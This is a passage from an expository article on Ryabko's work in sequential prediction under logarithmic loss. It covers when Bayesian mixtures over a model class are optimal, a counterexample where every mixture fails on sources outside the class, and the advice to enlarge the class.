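The difference may grow very slowly. If εₙ shrinks like 1/log₂ n, the guaranteed difference is only about 3.3 bits at n = 1,000,000. The member on which the mixture trails the fair coin also changes with n. On any fixed member, the mixture eventually overtakes the fair coin and stays ahead.

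The example also shows why the proof works by imitating a given rival instead of combining the best predictor for each n. Every string of length n begins some sequence in the class, so the fair coin has the smallest possible worst-case loss at every n. But its average loss never falls below one bit, so it is the worst choice in the long run.

The necessary correction can exceed any constant, and 8 log₂ n plus smaller terms is always enough. Ryabko's book lists the wide gap between these bounds as an open problem. The gap matters most for classes that are easy to learn. For coins, the best achievable loss is about ½ log₂ n + 1 bits, or 6 bits at n = 1,000, so a correction of 100 bits would be much larger than the loss itself. The known optimal predictors for coins and finite-memory processes are Bayesian, so the Bayesian method does better in these cases than the general bound guarantees.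 Ryabko thinks that building predictors for only some values of n, and reusing them in between, might reduce the factor of 8.

### Mixtures also suffice in the middle case

For some classes C, such as the stationary processes, no predictor solves the middle case, where we know only that some member of C has vanishing loss on the source. But Ryabko proved that whenever a solution exists, some mixture of countably many members of C is also a solution.

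This doesn't follow from the realizable theorem, because applying that theorem to the larger class of all sources that some member of C predicts would give a mixture that may include sources outside C. Ryabko instead assigns each such source a "parent", a member of C that predicts it. He then applies the covering argument to strings where the source's probability is not much below the rival's, and the parent's is not much below the source's. The final mixture contains only the parents.

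The theorem holds only in the limit. The book leaves open whether the middle case has a finite-time bound like the one for the realizable case.

### Prediction as a game against Nature

In decision theory, the realizable case is a game in which Nature chooses a source from C, the statistician chooses a predictor, and the statistician incurs the limiting average loss. A set of predictors is essentially complete if, for every predictor outside the set, some predictor inside it does at least as well against each of Nature's choices. Ryabko's 2017 result, which compares predictors on each member of C separately, means that the countable mixtures over C are essentially complete. Classical theorems of this kind, which go back to Abraham Wald, apply to more general losses but require technical conditions that his does not.

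When the game's minimax value is positive, every predictor can be improved. Suppose that ρ has a positive average loss on some member μ. The mixture ½ρ + ½μ loses at most one bit in total on μ, and at most one bit more than ρ on any other source. Its average loss is therefore zero on μ and no higher than ρ's elsewhere. For the deterministic sequences above, repeating this step reduces the loss on each added sequence from 0.918 bits per symbol to zero. The worst case stays at 0.918, because uncountably many sequences remain.

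Ryabko's theorem also shows that the statistician has a minimax strategy, a predictor that attains the smallest possible worst-case loss. A full minimax theorem would add that Nature can force the same loss even after revealing the probabilities with which it will choose the source. This holds for the deterministic sequences, where Nature can generate the sequence with a coin of bias 1/3 and reveal that it is doing so. Boris Ryabko and Robert Gallager showed in the 1970s that it also holds for any class when the game lasts a fixed number of symbols. The common value is then the channel capacity of the class. The book left open whether the theorem holds for the limiting average loss for every class C.

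## Can every Bayesian mixture fail when the source is outside the class?

Every Bayesian mixture can fail when the source is outside the class. Ryabko conjectured in 2011 that for some classes a predictor solves this non-realizable case but no Bayesian predictor does, and he proved it in 2016 in *Things Bayes can't do*. He built a class for which one predictor has vanishing regret on every source, while every Bayesian predictor over the class has regret that grows in proportion to the sequence length n on some source. The result covers continuous priors as well as countable mixtures.

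### A class on which every mixture pays twice

The alphabet has three symbols, 0, 1 and 2. The class contains one model for each binary sequence x in which the frequency of ones converges to p = 0.11 about as fast as it would for a coin that lands 1 with probability p. As long as the data have followed x, the model gives 1 a probability of 0.11 and 0 a probability of 0.89. Once the data depart from x, it gives 2 a probability of one forever. The forecasts before that point are the same for every x, so x determines only when the model switches to predicting 2.

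Suppose the source produces x itself. The model for x gives the first 1,000 symbols the same probability as the coin does. About 110 of them are ones, which add 3.18 bits each to the model's loss, and the rest are zeros, which add 0.17 bits each, for a total of about 500 bits. No other model in the class does better, and each eventually gives the data probability zero.

The coin, which is not in the class, also loses about 500 bits. Ryabko builds his good predictor by averaging, with equal weights, the coin, a uniform forecast over the three symbols, and a mixture of all sequences that contain only 2s from some point on. On x, this predictor loses at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits more than the coin. The third component covers the case where the source departs from x and then produces 2s, which the model for x would predict perfectly.

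Now take any prior W over the class. A model gives the string x₁…xₙ a positive probability only if its own sequence agrees with x on the first n−1 symbols, and that probability is always the coin's. Writing β for the coin, the mixture is therefore

φ(x₁…xₙ) = β(x₁…xₙ) · W(x₁…xₙ₋₁),

where the last factor is the total prior weight of the models whose sequences begin with x₁…xₙ₋₁. (Ryabko has W(x₁…xₙ), a difference of one symbol that doesn't affect the result.) The mixture's loss is the sum of two costs, −log₂ β for the coin's probability and −log₂ W for the prior weight.

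The second loss is about as large as the first. There are roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ plausible strings of 1,000 symbols, and the prior's total weight of one is divided among them. If we draw x by tossing the coin, the average of −log₂ W is smallest when W equals the coin's probabilities. That minimum is the coin's entropy, 0.5 bits per symbol. So every mixture loses about 1,000 bits on average, twice as much as the right model. A forecaster who gave 0 and 1 equal probabilities would lose the same. For p above about 0.24, the mixture does worse on average than a uniform forecast over all three symbols.

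No choice of prior avoids this on more than a small fraction of sequences. The chance that W's probability is more than 1,000 times the coin's is at most one in 1,000, so on at least 99.9% of sequences the second loss is at most about 13 bits below the first.

Suppose the prior weights are the coin's probabilities and the data have just produced a 0. Models whose sequences had a 1 at that position hold 11% of the remaining weight, and they now forecast a 2 with certainty. They keep that share because they assigned the 0 a probability of 0.89, as the other models did. The mixture therefore gives 2 a probability of 0.11 after a 0, and 0.89 after a 1. No 2 ever comes, but other models depart from the data at every step, so the mixture keeps incurring this loss on top of its loss from predicting the 0s and 1s.

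The same models are easy to predict when they generate the data. Data from the model for x typically have only about a one in 1,000 chance of following x for 20 steps, and they soon consist entirely of 2s. Some mixture therefore has vanishing loss on every member of the class. Some mixture also solves the middle case, because Ryabko's good predictor solves it, and whenever any predictor solves that case, some mixture does too. For this class, mixtures fail only in the non-realizable case.

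### Methods other than Bayes

Ryabko argues that other ways of combining the models also fail on this example, including minimum description length and prediction with expert advice. Minimum description length picks the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then the data with its help. Here that takes about 500 bits to specify enough of x and another 500 for the data. For logarithmic loss, the standard weights in prediction with expert advice are the Bayesian posterior weights. Each method penalizes a model for being one of many, but here the probability that even the right model gives the data is already too low to reduce further. It would have to be raised instead, and doing so as a general policy would ruin the predictions for other classes. Ryabko concludes that the only remedy is to disregard the models and do something else.

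This argument is informal, and its conclusion is too strong for this class. Any model whose sequence agrees with the data so far forecasts exactly as the coin does. A forecaster who drops each model as soon as its sequence departs from the data, and reserves a quickly shrinking probability for a 2, loses only about 500 bits. But the forecaster must know how the class was built to do this. A general method that uses only the probabilities the models gave to past symbols cannot tell whether a model's sequence has just departed from the data.

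### Which classes are safe?

A counterexample needs an uncountable class, because the mixture inequality guarantees that any countable class has a mixture with bounded regret against each of its members on every sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, applies this inequality to the class of all computable predictors, those that a computer can calculate. This class is countable because there are only countably many programs. The resulting mixture is not computable, since no computable predictor can have the same guarantee, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it predicts badly, and some other computable predictor forecasts that sequence perfectly.

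Countability also helps a forecaster only in the long run. Suppose we shrink Ryabko's class to a countable one that still contains, for every finite binary string, a model whose sequence begins with that string. The earlier calculation still applies at n = 1,000, so every mixture loses about 1,000 bits on average, while the best model loses about 500. On the sequence of any fixed model, the mixture's extra loss eventually stops growing, but the forecaster may run out of data before then.

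Some uncountable classes are safe too. A class is safe if it has a countable subset that comes close to every member on every string, and the class of finite-memory processes has such a subset. Ryabko's counterexample doesn't, because any two of its models are infinitely far apart, with each giving positive probability to strings that the other rules out.

If every model in a class is deterministic and some predictor has vanishing regret, then some Bayesian mixture does too, however large the class is. For such a class, the non-realizable case reduces to the realizable one, where mixtures are enough.

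Ryabko's book leaves open which classes avoid this failure in general. Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, says there are no criteria for checking whether a given class does, only fairly small examples of classes that do, such as countable sets and specific parametric families.

### Ryabko's advice: enlarge the class

Based on these results, the 2019 paper recommends choosing a model class large enough to contain the source, even if no single predictor's loss then vanishes on every member of the class.

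The last chapter of Ryabko's book opens with a statistician who has a large class of models that captures some aspects of a phenomenon. She doesn't understand the other aspects and has no hope that the class contains the source. She accepts that her loss may never vanish, but she still wants to use what the models capture. She could treat them as experts and minimize regret, but she would first have to find out whether that is possible for her class. She could instead enlarge the class by allowing everything she doesn't understand to be arbitrary. Ryabko recommends this second option because some mixture over the larger class is then certain to be near-optimal.

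One of his examples is a process whose large fluctuations are predictable but whose small ones are not. Suppose a price makes a large rise, small rise, small fall or large fall each day. The enlarged class could contain every process in which a finite-memory process determines whether each day brings a large rise, a large fall or a small move, while the direction of the small moves is arbitrary. A predictor that learns the finite-memory process well and gives each direction of a small move probability one half loses at most one bit on each day with a small move, plus a loss from learning that becomes negligible per day. If 80% of days bring small moves, the total loss is at most 0.8 bits per day in the long run. A predictor that gives all four outcomes equal probabilities can lose two bits per day.

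Following the advice also fixes the counterexample, where the sources that cause trouble are the sequences x, none of which belongs to the class. Suppose we replace each model with a deterministic one that gives its sequence x probability one, and use the coin's probabilities as the prior. The mixture then gives every string exactly the coin's probability and loses about 500 bits on 1,000 symbols. A mixture of the original models with the same prior loses about 1,000 bits, because it counts the uncertainty about the next symbol of x twice, once in each model and again in the prior.

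### Objections to the advice

The counterexample is artificial, and proving that every mixture fails for some class doesn't show that this happens for the classes people use. For finite-memory processes, a mixture has vanishing regret on any source, and the class doesn't need to be enlarged. Ryabko accepts that his recommendation is irrelevant where we already know how to find an optimal predictor by other means. He bases his argument on the classes for which nobody knows how to find one, and on the lack of any general test.

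A larger class may also guarantee very little. For the class of all binary processes, a forecaster can attain the minimax value by always giving both outcomes probability 1/2, without learning anything from the data. Smaller enlargements can have the same effect. If a source can switch between coins at a limited rate, a forecaster can still learn something between switches. But Ryabko points out that if the source can switch between finite-memory processes instead, with no limit on the length of the memory, the data may be completely unpredictable.

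Ryabko replies that choosing a model always involves a trade-off, since the class has to be large enough to describe the data and small enough to learn. Practitioners usually accept a class that is too small to describe the data, but he would rather accept one that is too large to learn, because we can still find the best predictor even if its loss never vanishes. His theorem supports this choice, since it compares the mixture with any rival on each member of the class separately, not only in the worst case. A forecaster can also average a mixture over the old class with a mixture over the new one. The average's loss is at most one bit more than that of either mixture, so enlarging the class need not sacrifice the old mixture's performance.

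The forecaster must still find a good prior for the larger class, which Ryabko calls a separate problem but one that Bayesians are used to. He adds that the arbitrary parts are easy because a uniform distribution over all sequences is a good prior for them. It is harder to decide which parts are arbitrary and to describe the rest correctly. In the price example, if the large moves don't follow a finite-memory process, the source is outside the enlarged class too. Ryabko acknowledges that modelling may be harder with this approach than with regret minimization.

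Ryabko offers the middle case as a compromise because it doesn't require the class to contain the source, and mixtures over the original class are enough whenever a solution exists. But no solution exists for the stationary processes. The compromise also doesn't help the statistician in his last chapter if, as she expects, all her models have a permanent loss.

### Other work on wrong models

Enlarging the class is a familiar strategy in other work. *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (2026) describes using a family large enough to contain almost every reasonably possible source, such as the family of all computable distributions. It separately treats the "mismatched" problem, in which the forecaster uses one fixed distribution that only approximates the source.

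Feder and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, found that much less enlargement is enough when the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. In their main example, the models are normal distributions with variance one and an unknown mean in a bounded region, while the true distribution can be anything. For a mean known to lie in an interval of length 10, the smallest worst-case regret is approximately

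½ log₂(n / 2πe) + log₂ 10,

or 6.3 bits after 1,000 observations. In the limit, this is the same as when the true distribution is one of the models. Against arbitrary sequences of observations, the best possible regret is about 0.7 bits higher. Not everything carries over from the realizable case, however. The standard Bayesian mixture doesn't attain the lower figure, and the predictor that does needs extra protection against extreme observations.

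Feder and Polyanskiy also explain why sources outside the class add so little to the regret. If even the best model loses c bits per observation on a source, the regret over n observations is the forecaster's loss minus cn. When a source is far from the class, the models predict it badly too, so the sources that produce the largest regret are very close to the class. It is therefore enough to add the distributions just outside the class and then treat the problem as realizable.

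This second result requires the set of possible sources to be learnable, meaning that the minimax loss over n observations grows more slowly than n. Ryabko's counterexample violates this condition because, for every binary string, its sources include a sequence that begins with that string, so no predictor can guarantee a loss below n bits at time n. Ryabko's sources can also have any dependence between symbols, whereas independent draws from one distribution keep giving information about the same unknown quantity.

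Forecasters who use a single fitted model instead of a mixture can have much higher regret when the model is wrong, even with independent data. Feder and Polyanskiy cite a 2005 result by Peter Grünwald and Steven de Rooij for a family of models with one parameter. If the forecaster always uses the model that best fits the past, the regret grows like (c/2) log n, where c is the variance of the data divided by the variance under the best model. When c is 4, the regret after 1,000 observations is about 20 bits, compared with about 5 bits for the best methods.

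In *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026), Vituri and Feder study the closest counterpart to Ryabko's question, a "constrained" problem in which the source may lie outside the model class but the forecaster must use a mixture over that class. Their examples are coins, Markov models and other smooth families in which a few numbers describe each model, and they compute good priors numerically. Small changes in those numbers usually have little effect on a model's forecasts, so a prior can cover the whole family with an extra loss that grows only logarithmically in n. In Ryabko's counterexample, specifying a model takes an entire infinite sequence, and the extra loss grows in proportion to n.

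Vituri and Feder also consider forecasters who can use any predictor. The usual solution is then a mixture over the larger set of possible sources, as Ryabko recommends. Under certain regularity conditions, though, most of the mixture's weight lies close to the original model class.
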